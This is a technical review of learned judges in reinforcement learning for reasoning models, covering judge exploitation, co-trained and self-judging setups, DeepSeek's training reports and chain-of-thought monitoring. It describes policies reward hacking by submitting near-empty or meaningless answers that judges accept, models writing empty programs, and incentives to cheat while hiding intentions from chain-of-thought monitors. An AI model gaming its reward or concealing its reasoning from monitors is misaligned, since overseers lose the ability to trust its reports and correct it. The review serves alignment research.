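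A 1.5-billion-parameter judge was fine-tuned on about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's labels for answers to 1,000 problems. Among answers that the program had rejected, this raised the share of right answers the judge recognised from 49% to 62%, and the share of its accepted answers that were right from 68% to 73%.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with each version. The accuracy figures are averages over six test sets, using the best checkpoint from each run.

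| Answer checking | Accuracy | Exploited? |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 55.0 | no |
| Program and untuned judge | 57.3 | no |
| Program and tuned judge | 55.6 | after about 450 iterations |

At around iteration 450, the reward from the tuned judge jumped, while GPT-4o's assessment of the policy's answers fell. Test accuracy then collapsed. The policy had learned to submit either an almost empty answer or a long stretch of meaningless text. The same thing happened on a second mathematics dataset after about 400 iterations and on a science dataset after about 200.

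Each iteration used 8,192 answers, so by iteration 450 the policy had submitted about 3.7 million. A kind of answer that appears once in a million would have turned up three or four times. The static test had 8,000 examples, all genuine attempts at a problem.

Huang and colleagues also attacked the judges directly with junk answers to 471 problems. These are the shares that four of the judges accepted:

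| Junk answer | Untuned judge | Tuned judge | general-verifier | xVerify, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening phrase meant to sway the judge | 21.7% | 35.0% | 22.1% | 0.2% |
| Almost empty answer | 23.6% | 29.5% | 5.9% | 0.2% |
| Meaningless text | 20.8% | 10.6% | 18.1% | 0.0% |

Tuning made the judge more vulnerable to the first two kinds of junk but halved its acceptance of meaningless text, which the policy later exploited anyway. The untuned judge also had serious weaknesses, but Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy wasn't strong enough to find them. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that a flaw matters only if the policy writes the relevant pattern often enough to be rewarded for it.

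Tuning a judge does not always make it easier to exploit, as the other two judges in the table, which are also tuned, show. With general-verifier, the policy did better than with the program alone on the second mathematics dataset (60.6 against 58.7) and on the science one (45.0 against 41.4). With xVerify, which gives a verdict without an analysis, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment for the whole run. The prompt for the tuned judge that failed included the original question, unlike the prompt for its untuned version, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. The comparison does show that a judge that scores better on genuine answers is not necessarily better to train against.

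### A separate judge rewarded for its overall verdict

*RL Tango* (2025) describes a generative step judge that trains alongside the policy. The judge reads a complete solution, marks each step "Correct" or "Incorrect", and ends with a verdict on the whole. An answer checker determines whether the solution is right. The judge's reward does not depend on whether its step verdicts are true. It earns 1 point if its overall verdict matches the checker's, plus up to 0.8 points for format, which includes justifying every step.

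The policy, however, learns from those step verdicts. In a solution with K steps, each step earns +1/K if the judge approves it and −1/K if not. The method normalises these rewards across the rollouts for a problem and adds up the results from each step onwards, as *DeepSeekMath* does. The final advantage is

(1 − α) × outcome advantage + α × step advantage

With GRPO, α starts at 0.1 and shrinks to 0.001 during training, partly to limit reward hacking. The policy gets three updates for each judge update.

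Dividing by K is meant to stop the policy from gaining by changing the number of steps, but the normalisation partly undoes this. Suppose the judge approves every step of two solutions, one with two steps and one with four. Their rewards are 1/2 and 1/4 per step, and the mean over all six steps is 1/3. The first step of the short solution then gets a step advantage of +2.83, and the first step of the long one −2.83. If the judge rejects every step in both, the signs reverse, and the policy gains by splitting bad work into more steps. With α at 0.1 or less, the effect is probably small.

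Early in training, the judge's reward also quickly taught it to call every solution wrong, which scored well because most of the policy's first solutions were wrong. Its step verdicts then became poor guidance for the policy. The researchers fixed this by giving more weight to the rarer kind of solution. If four in five solutions are wrong, each right one counts twice as much as each wrong one.

The policy in the main experiment had 7 billion parameters and trained for 200 updates:

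| Test set | GRPO | GRPO with the co-trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 74.6 | 81.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 36.9 | 43.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Average of the five | 37.0 | 46.1 |
| Average of four sets outside mathematics | 57.6 | 61.1 |

The doubling on AIME 2025 came from solving three more of the 30 problems. The gains on MATH500 and OlympiadBench are more convincing, since they amount to dozens of problems each, and two other training algorithms showed similar gains.

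On MATH500, the policy matched GRPO's final accuracy after 60 updates. That count excludes the computation used to run and train the judge, including 40 updates to the judge before the policy's training began. Reaching that accuracy took slightly more computation than the whole GRPO run, and the full 200 updates took about 2.7 times as much, assuming that an analysis is about as long as the solution and using the rule of thumb that training on a token takes three times as much computation as generating it. A longer GRPO run would show how much of the gain could be achieved with the same computation but no judge.

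### Whether sound step verdicts follow

The finished judge scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, which Xiong and colleagues compare with StepWiser's 61.9. *RL Tango* calls 43.9 the best result for a model of its size, but its comparison omits Qwen's 7-billion-parameter judge, which was released four months earlier and scored 73.5. The model could find some errors without any step labels. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from the same family as the judge's starting model, scored 32.6 with prompting alone.

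A test with 1.5-billion-parameter models gives more direct evidence. The task was to take the last letter of each word in a list and join them. A program can label every step of a solution, and the researchers used these labels only for measurement. As the judge trained on its overall verdicts, its step verdicts became more accurate too.

This is the most favourable task possible, because one wrong letter makes the whole answer wrong. A judge can hardly get the overall verdict right without checking the letters. In mathematics the verdict depends less on checking each step, because a solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. If the judge flags the line about two days in a day and therefore calls the mask solution wrong, it loses its point, since 12 is the right answer, and training discourages that analysis. The ProcessBench annotators found a wrong step in more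 than half of the Omni-MATH solutions that reached the right answer, so this conflict would be common on hard problems.

A judge could even get full marks with step verdicts that add no information to the outcome reward. It could work out whether the answer is right, then approve every step of right solutions and reject every step of wrong ones. For the two mask rollouts, the step advantages would be +2 and +1 for rollout A, and −2 and −1 for rollout B. These repeat the outcome reward with extra weight on the early steps, so they still reinforce the false line.

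Outcome supervision doesn't guarantee accurate step verdicts, but it can produce them if checking the steps is the easiest way to reach the right overall verdict. Whether it is depends on the model and the problems. Fan and colleagues trained a stronger reasoning model on overall verdicts alone, and it scored 85.2 on ProcessBench.

Rewarding the judge for finding the error would close this gap. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-M1*, do this for a judge of images. They argue that a judge rewarded only for its verdict can score well by guessing or by following superficial patterns. When an image is faulty, their judge must also draw a box around the fault, and a program measures the overlap with a labelled box. Multiplying the two rewards together helped little, because the judge earns nothing for a good box until its verdict is right. Training the two tasks separately worked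 better. For written solutions, the equivalent of the box is the number of the first wrong step, which requires step labels. (DeepSeekMath-V2 instead uses a second check on whether the errors a judge reports really exist.)

### Step rewards from a model that predicts outcomes

PRIME, the method of Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, also learns from final answers, but it connects the step rewards to the outcome more tightly. The judge starts as a copy of the policy's starting model. A second copy stays unchanged as a reference. The reward for each token is

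β × log(probability from the judge ÷ probability from the reference)

where β is 0.05. Adding these rewards over the whole solution and applying the function σ gives the judge's estimate of the probability that the solution is right. After each batch of rollouts, an answer checker labels the solutions and the judge is updated to make these estimates more accurate. The policy then learns from the token rewards and the outcome reward together.

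The judge and the reference start as identical copies, so every token initially scores zero. Training leads the judge to give tokens typical of correct solutions a higher probability than the reference does. If the judge gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the reference gives it 0.20, the token scores 0.05 × log(1.5), or about 0.02. For a solution that the judge rates as 90% likely to be correct, the token scores add up to about 2.2.

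These rewards measure changes in predicted success, not correctness, so PRIME is likely to reward the line about two days in a day. The error that can reach the policy also differs from the one in RL Tango. For any one solution, the judge's training constrains only the total reward. How the judge divides that total among the steps depends on what it has learned from other solutions, so it can predict the outcome perfectly and still credit the wrong step.

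*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced this kind of reward, reports that adding step labels from *Math-Shepherd* to the judge's training brought no improvement. Those labels come from rollouts, so they mostly repeat information about success. The result doesn't rule out that human step labels would help.

Cui and colleagues used PRIME to train a 7-billion-parameter policy and tested it on seven sets of mathematics and programming problems. After 240 training steps, it averaged 41.0%, compared with 36.9% for a policy trained on outcomes alone. PRIME reached the same training reward as outcome-only training in 40% as many steps. Each step took 28% longer according to the paper's timings (24% according to its text), so PRIME needed about half the time overall. The judge writes no analysis, so it needs much less compute than a generative judge.

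The most useful experiment compares a frozen judge with an updated one. Cui and colleagues trained a judge in advance on 500,000 additional solutions, then used it in two runs. The frozen judge became steadily worse at telling the policy's right solutions from its wrong ones, while the updated judge became better, and the policy trained with it also did better. A judge that started as a copy of the policy's starting model, with no advance training, did best. Cui and colleagues suggest that this judge suited the policy because it had learned only from the policy's own solutions.

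This is good evidence for updating a judge, but they measured accuracy for whole solutions, so it doesn't show that the credit for individual steps improved. *RL Tango* reports ProcessBench scores of 35.1 for the PRIME team's judge, 42.1 for the best of the other scoring judges, and 43.9 for the co-trained generative judge.

### One model that solves and judges

In the third arrangement, the same weights write the solutions and judge them. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way on programming problems. When solving, it earns 1 point for a program that passes every test and 0 otherwise. When judging, it reads two of its own programs and gives each a score, rescaled to a number v between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one, the reward for each score is

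1 − |v − y| if v is within 0.2 of y, and 0 otherwise

and the judging reward is the average of the two. It judges whole programs, not steps.

Two kinds of collapse led to this design. Without the 0.2 limit, the model learned to give every program a middling score. A score of 0.5 then always gets a reward of 0.5, whether or not the program works. A confident score gets at least as much on average if the model can distinguish working programs from broken ones at all, but its reward varies more. With the limit, a score of 0.5 gets no reward, so the model has to give scores closer to 0 or 1 to be rewarded.

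The other collapse affected the solutions. If the model could earn judging rewards on two incorrect programs, it tended to write empty or obviously broken ones. These are very easy to judge, so the model could give both a score near 0 and earn nearly the full judging reward without solving the problem.

An empty program gets no reward for solving, and the judging reward applies only to the text of the judgement. The judging reward must therefore have affected the solutions through the weights that both tasks share. On a hard problem where every program fails, all the solving rewards are equal and GRPO gets no signal from them, so little discourages the model from writing empty programs.

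Singh and colleagues remedy this by training the model's judging only on pairs with at least one correct program. If the model writes only empty programs, no pair qualifies and it earns no judging reward. It still has a smaller incentive to write some empty programs, since a correct program paired with an empty one is easy to judge. The solving reward works against this because empty programs fail their tests.

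With these safeguards, training the model to judge made it better at solving. The ordinary version used all eight rollouts per problem for solutions, while the combined version used four for solutions and four for judgements. With one attempt per problem, the combined version solved 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points more problems on the three test sets. Unlike most of the experiments with step judges, this comparison keeps the number of rollouts equal.

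### Models that judge their own steps

Some methods apply the same idea to individual steps. In their survey of process reward models, Zheng and colleagues describe Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models, in which a model evaluates the chains of reasoning it writes. They also describe Self-PRM, which found that a model can learn to judge steps during ordinary reinforcement learning, without separate training as a judge. The information-gain reward of Wang and colleagues also belongs here because it uses the policy's own probabilities, although it measures them against a known answer.

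When a model rewards its own steps, its errors directly affect the policy. A model that writes a false rule because it has learned the rule as true will probably also approve it. The approval leads the model to write the false rule more often, and if the judgements are also used as training data for judging, the model approves the rule more confidently. Nothing in this loop distinguishes a mistake made in both writing and judging from a sound step.

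Evidence from whole solutions suggests that the problem is real. When Singh and colleagues had a model score its own programs one at a time, it often gave most of them top marks. For one coding problem, 12 of its 16 programs got 10 out of 10, although only four were correct. Asking it to compare two programs worked better, because it had to find a difference between them. Comparing steps is harder to set up, because the two steps must follow the same text, as they do in PRISM's training pairs.

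### Keeping up and drifting together

The argument for updating a judge is that the policy keeps producing text the judge has never seen. PRIME tested a frozen judge, and Singh and colleagues tested a version of their model that learned to judge from programs collected before training. On all three test sets, this version was worse at choosing among its later programs than the version that learned from fresh ones.

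*RL Tango* also includes a comparison with a frozen judge on the last-letter task. With the frozen judge, the policy made no progress for the first 20 updates and ended below plain GRPO. But that judge was inaccurate from the beginning, so the comparison shows that a bad judge does harm and leaves open whether a good judge has to be updated.

An updated judge also has to learn fast enough to correct its errors before the policy collapses. When Cheng and colleagues added up a fixed judge's step scores, their policy collapsed within about 25 updates. At RL Tango's rate of one judge update for every three policy updates, a judge would have been updated only about eight times by then.

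The argument against updating the judge is that it and the policy can drift together. RL Tango's reward allows this. Suppose the policy finds a style of step that the judge always marks "Correct", even in solutions that fail. The judge can still earn its full reward by calling such a solution wrong overall. The policy's step rewards then rise while the judge's reward stays high, so both training curves look healthy. Only the outcome reward and the shrinking weight on the step rewards limit the damage. Because that weight ends at 0.001, the stable training in the experiment is only weak evidence of how reliable the judge would be if the policy depended on it.

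The researchers also argue that the judge is harder to exploit because it samples its verdicts, so the same step doesn't always get the same reward. Sampling adds noise but doesn't remove the incentive to exploit the judge. A false step that the judge approves 70% of the time still earns +0.4/K on average, and training averages over thousands of rollouts.

PRIME limits this kind of drift because its token rewards have to add up to the prediction. If a failed solution has a total of 2.2, the judge has made a large error, and the next update pushes the total down. Wrong solutions therefore can't keep receiving large totals for long. Particular steps could still receive undeserved credit, offset by lower credit elsewhere in the same solution.

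### Checkable outcomes as an anchor

RL Tango, PRIME and V1 all use checkable outcomes both to reward the policy and to train the judge. Researchers have tested checkable outcomes with step judges more than any other remedy. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments with a fixed judge, every run without checkable rewards ended in collapse. Adding these rewards on a tenth of the problems prevented the collapse, unless the step scores had too much weight. None of the three co-training experiments removed the checkable outcomes to test their effect.

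V1 shows that anchoring training to checkable outcomes isn't always enough. Tests determined every reward for solving problems, but the model still drifted towards writing empty programs until the pairing rule stopped it. Checking outcomes also can't reveal a false step that leads to a right answer.

The answer checks used to train a judge can also be wrong. Huang and colleagues tested three answer-checking programs. Nearly all the answers they accepted were right, but on the hardest of four datasets they rejected between 12% and 22% of the right answers, mostly because of unusual formatting. They also rejected more right answers from stronger models. A judge trained on such outcomes learns to treat some sound solutions as wrong, which in PRIME lowers the credit for their steps.

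### Human labels and separate weights

New human labels could reveal errors that outcomes don't, including false steps in solutions with right answers. Lightman and colleagues tested part of this remedy by retraining their judge between rounds of step labelling. But they didn't train the policy on the judge's rewards, so the experiment can't show whether new labels would arrive quickly enough to stop the policy from exploiting the judge. RL Tango, PRIME and V1 used no human step labels during training.

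Retraining a judge many times would require a lot of relabelled data, but noticing a problem requires much less. If a policy has started using a particular false step in 5% of its solutions, a random sample of 100 solutions will contain at least one example 99% of the time. People could read such a sample every 50 updates or so, though they would have to check every step, including those the judge approved.

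Separate weights prevent the collapse in V1, because rewards for judging can no longer change the model that writes the solutions. But the policy can still learn to produce steps that the judge wrongly approves. RL Tango and PRIME both use separate weights with step rewards, but neither compares them with shared weights in an otherwise identical run. PRIME's results suggest that the judge doesn't have to come from a different model, since a judge that began as a copy of the policy's starting model worked best. It may have worked because an outside checker supplied the labels, a correction that a copy trained on its own verdicts would lack.

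### A judge kept out of training

A held-out judge never affects the policy's rewards. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as a held-out judge. At each checkpoint, they sampled answers to 1,000 training problems and compared GPT-4o's assessment with the training judge's reward. The gap between the two revealed the exploitation at around iteration 450. GPT-4o was suitable for checking answers because its verdicts on 1,000 ordinary examples agreed closely with those of two people (kappa 0.93).

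A held-out judge only detects exploitation. The developer still has to stop the run, return to an earlier checkpoint or repair the judge used in training. If the developer repeatedly uses held-out scores to choose judges or checkpoints, those scores also begin to influence which policy is kept, and the held-out judge gradually becomes less independent.

The closest equivalent for steps in these experiments is the last-letter task in RL Tango, where a program independently checked the step verdicts. On real mathematics, the step-checkers are much less reliable than the answer-checkers, and GPT-4o scored only 61.9 on ProcessBench. A held-out step judge might also share the training judge's weaknesses, such as accepting redundant steps, in which case both scores would rise as the policy padded its solutions. People would need to check the held-out judge's verdicts on solutions from late in training,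 when the policy has had the most time to adapt to the training judge's errors.

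## What developers report from large training runs

Most of the training experiments described so far used policies of 1 to 32 billion parameters and ran for a few hundred updates. AI companies work at a much larger scale. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the 671-billion-parameter R1-Zero for 10,400 updates on 512 solutions each, or about 5.3 million solutions in total, compared with 5,600 for TP-GRPO's small policy. If a policy exploits a flaw in a judge only after thousands of updates, the flaw may show up only in a developer's run.

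These reports are hard to interpret. Companies choose what to publish, and they rarely train a second large model that differs only in its reward. Outsiders can't repeat the run, and some of the details they would need are commercial secrets. A company has little reason to invent a failure, so a reported failure is fairly credible. The company's explanation for it is less reliable if nobody tested other explanations.

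### Why DeepSeek left process rewards out of R1

DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for correct answers and for following a required format. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) list process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts. They found that such a model was good at ranking finished responses and could help guide a search, but they judged its benefits too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. They add that their failure doesn't show that the approach can't work.

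Their account is a single paragraph that gives no accuracy figures and doesn't identify the judge or the formula that combined its scores. The formula could matter a great deal. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training failed when they added up a judge's step scores, but the policy improved when they used the same judge's lowest score. DeepSeek's earlier paper, *DeepSeekMath*, added up the scores. If the R1 team did the same, the formula may have caused some of the trouble that they attribute to process rewards in general.

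One of their objections is that steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Later methods avoid this problem in mathematics. Xiong et al. taught a policy to mark its own steps, which also made the judge more accurate, and He et al. merged the steps of long solutions into larger thoughts. PRIME doesn't need steps, because it gives every token its own reward. But a method can depend heavily on how the policy formats its work. SRaR lost nearly all its advantage over outcome rewards when the policy was no longer prompted to put a heading on each step.

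Guo and colleagues also doubted that anyone could label the correctness of steps at scale, because models might label them badly and people are slow. This was reasonable at the time, when open judges did poorly on ProcessBench. Fan and colleagues have since trained a small judge, without any step labels, that scores 85.2 on ProcessBench. The objection is now much weaker for mathematics, at least for solutions of five to nine steps like those in ProcessBench. It still applies to other sciences and to logic, where Sun and colleagues found judges markedly worse at detecting errors.

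Their strongest claim is that a learned step judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking". The stress tests support this when the judge provides the only reward, since all of Cheng and colleagues' judge-only runs eventually failed. But several policies trained without collapsing when they had checkable answers and a limit on the step rewards, so "inevitably" is too strong for runs of that length. It is unknown whether the same safeguards would last for 10,400 updates. One of Cheng and colleagues' runs collapsed after 360 good updates, despite its checkable answers.

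DeepSeek trained R1, the model it built after R1-Zero, partly on general requests, where no program can check the answer. For these it used reward models trained on preferences and safety labels. It included the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because more training on them could lead to reward hacking. The reward models scored whole responses, so this is some direct evidence of a problem with learned rewards in general rather than with step judging.

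Guo and colleagues, who trained R1, considered two kinds of reward robust: fixed rules, and a language model that compares an answer with a known one. Huang and colleagues later showed that a policy can exploit the second kind. Retraining a judge can also take less compute than the R1 team feared. PRIME updates its judge after every batch, and each training step takes only about a quarter longer, although its judge writes no analysis and has been tested on a far smaller policy than R1.

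### A proof checker, and a check on the checker

Ten months after R1, DeepSeek published a model that learned from a generative judge. The task was proving theorems, where there is often no final answer for a program to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first collected 17,503 competition problems and had an existing model write proofs. Mathematical experts gave a random sample of these proofs one of three scores:

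- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

They then trained a checker to list the flaws in a proof and give it a score. If the output has the right format, the checker's reward is

1 − |checker's score − experts' score|

This has the same weakness as rewarding a judge for its overall verdict, as RL Tango does. Suppose the experts gave a proof 0.5 because it omits a case. A checker that misses the omission but reports a nonexistent algebra mistake still receives the full reward if it also gives 0.5.

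To fix this, experts rated a set of the checker's analyses, and the team trained a second model to predict those ratings. The second model assesses whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. The team multiplies the checker's reward by this rating, which ranges from 0 to 1, so a correct score supported only by an invented flaw can now receive no reward. The average rating of the checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But these ratings came from the second model, and the checker was trained to raise them, so new expert ratings would be better evidence. The second model also focuses on flaws that the checker reports, so the checker loses reward for missing a flaw only if its score is wrong as a result.

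The prover, the model that writes the proofs, has to add an assessment of its own work. Its reward is

0.76 × (checker's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (reward for the self-assessment)

The self-assessment earns the same kind of reward as the checker did. It has to match the checker's score, and the flaws it lists have to be real. This makes it worthwhile to admit mistakes:

| Checker's score for the proof | Reward if the prover assesses it accurately | Reward if the prover calls it perfect |
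|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

The team added this part because the prover tended to call its own proofs correct even when the checker easily found flaws in them.

In each round, DeepSeek trained the checker, then trained the prover, starting from the checker's weights. As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, and the team began to label the proofs automatically. The checker analysed each proof many times, and other analyses voted on whether the flaws it reported were real. If enough confirmed analyses gave the lowest score, that score became the label. If no analysis found a real flaw, the proof was labelled 1. The team sent the remaining proofs to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds, it used no human labels.

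Repeating the analysis helps with flaws that the checker sometimes detects. If one analysis detects a flaw 5% of the time, at least one of 64 will detect it 96% of the time. A flaw that the checker never detects gets the label 1 however many times the analysis is repeated, and training on that label teaches the next checker to accept it. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figure.

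### Results at competitions

Experts marked the prover's best proofs from three competitions. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human participant scored 90.

These results required a very large search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight analyses to write 512 revised versions, and repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds.

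The expert marks are the best evidence that the prover had not just learned to write flawed proofs that pass the checker. The search selected proofs using the checker's scores, and the experts agreed that the proofs that passed all 64 checks were correct. The three competitions had only 24 problems in total, but DeepSeek's experts also marked the prover's work on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems from Google DeepMind. The prover beat Google DeepMind's DeepThink model on the easier half and was competitive with it on the harder half. Shao and colleagues report that the prover also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems of their own, but they marked that test with their checker instead of experts. Only the prover had been trained to pass this checker, so the comparison favours it.

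None of these tests compares the prover with a copy trained without the checker or with a checker that lacked the second check. The results show that a very large model can learn to write good proofs under this system, but not how much each part contributed.

### Whether a list of flaws is credit for steps

The checker lists flaws step by step, but DeepSeek trained the prover with GRPO using only a score for the whole response. The sound steps of a flawed proof therefore get the same advantage as the false step, as they would with an outcome reward.

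The reward now depends on the quality of the reasoning. An outcome reward gives full marks to the mask solution despite the phrase "2 days in a day", but a checker that followed DeepSeek's scale should give it less than 1. Over many rollouts, solutions with that line would score worse than solutions without it, so training would gradually make the line less likely. The score also doesn't rise with the number of correct steps, so it doesn't encourage padding the way a sum of step scores does.

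Identifying individual flaws helps the prover revise a proof, because it can read what was wrong and change that part. A developer could also use these flaws in training, as CAPO does with flagged steps. This might help, given SRaR's advantage over RaR, which gives one score per solution.

### The cost of rewarding text that people read

DeepSeek's checker reads the finished proof, not the chain of thought, which is the longer working that the model writes first. A judge that credits steps in the chain of thought has to read it, and the judge's rewards then shape text that people and automated monitors also use to find out what the model is doing.

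OpenAI researchers report in *CoT Monitoring* that as they scaled up reinforcement learning, their models discovered reward hacks that were more complex and harder to detect. Reading the chain of thought offered a new way to find them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that a deployed model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat.

The argument against rewarding the chain of thought is that a judge can penalise only what the policy writes. CAPO, for example, gives 2 for a right answer and −1 for a flagged step. When a policy gets past the answer checker with an illegitimate shortcut, a step that describes the shortcut earns 1 if the judge flags it. If the policy doesn't describe the shortcut, the judge may have nothing to flag, and the step earns 2. An honest attempt that fails earns 0. The policy therefore gains most by continuing to cheat without writing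 about it. OpenAI has found that simply training a model not to mention reward hacking doesn't solve the problem.

TP-GRPO has a milder version of this conflict. Its judge finds mistakes in correct solutions mainly where the policy points them out. When six of eight rollouts succeed, a mistaken thought that the policy acknowledges gets an advantage of −0.17, while the same thought would get +0.58 if the judge considered it correct. This creates an incentive for the policy to stop acknowledging mistakes. The need to reach the right answer counters that incentive, because a policy that no longer corrects itself will fail more often.

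Process supervision is meant to reward sound reasoning, not reasoning that looks harmless. A judge that accepts a step only if it follows from the previous ones should encourage the policy to show its work. Training on answers alone doesn't guarantee readable reasoning. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek applied R1's helpfulness reward only to the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning, but its safety reward also covered the chain of thought.

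DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that a reward can make a text more informative, since the prover gets a higher reward for reporting a flaw in its proof than for denying it. This works because the checker examines the proof independently and can find the flaw anyway. It would work less well for an intention that appears only in the chain of thought. Checking whether each step is correct also doesn't show whether the written steps determined the answer. The judge may also reward style, which accounted for 43% of the gain in a judge's score in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment.

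In a study covered in The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, researchers at OpenAI and three universities gave models instructions about the chain of thought, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in it. Most models complied less than 10% of the time, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers reduced compliance by more than a factor of ten. This is encouraging for monitoring, because it suggests that these models can't easily disguise their reasoning when asked. But it doesn't settle the question about step judges, because step rewards would train the text of the reasoning directly, and a model that fails to follow an instruction could still adapt over thousands of updates.

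### When graders read the reasoning by accident

OpenAI and Anthropic both consider making the reward depend on the chain of thought an error, and both have made it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical fault that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The fault affected three models (Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) and went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI found its own cases when it built a detection system and used it to scan earlier training runs. The graders in these incidents scored whole rollouts rather than individual steps, but the incidents are rare evidence from large models of what happens when a judge reads the reasoning.

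Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's evidence. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader, which could see the chain of thought, scored 1.5% of rollouts. OpenAI found that seeing the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the graders' rewards. Its measure of how well monitors can use the reasoning also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training and found that measure unaffected, a control that developers seldom provide. It also ran several smaller experiments, nearly all with more affected samples than any of the released models. The amounts of training tested didn't change the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI examined.

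The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the error had raised. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too rare for these tests to detect. Two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts differ, which would hide an extra 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning. If the whole run contained ten trillion tokens (the reviewer's guess), 1% of the affected 1.5% would still be 1.5 billion tokens.

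A policy might also learn to leave out something it rarely writes. Suppose it mentions a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected rollouts and the grader marks it down each time. That is only 15 rollouts in a million (the review prints a figure ten times as high), so the policy could stop mentioning the goal without changing the overall measure. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the error had suppressed this kind of information.

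These findings are less reassuring for step judges. In the incidents, the accidental graders saw a small share of the rollouts, and the reasoning hardly affected their scores. A step judge typically reads every rollout, and its scores for the reasoning are meant to change the reward. Training would therefore put far more pressure on the reasoning than it did in any of the incidents.

Hiding the chain of thought from graders may not fully protect it. Redwood Research notes that rewarding a model's final output can also change its reasoning, and that a new model can inherit problems when it learns from an older model's text. DeepSeek's approach of judging only the finished proof therefore reduces the pressure on the chain of thought but may not remove it.

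Outsiders have had to take much of this evidence on trust. The review did not have access to the amount of computation in OpenAI's training, which is commercially sensitive, although this determines how much even a weak effect could matter. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside organisations access to internal material, including training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, METR, will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. With that access, an assessor could count the rollouts scored by a grader that had read the reasoning, and compare those scores with those of a grader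 that had not.
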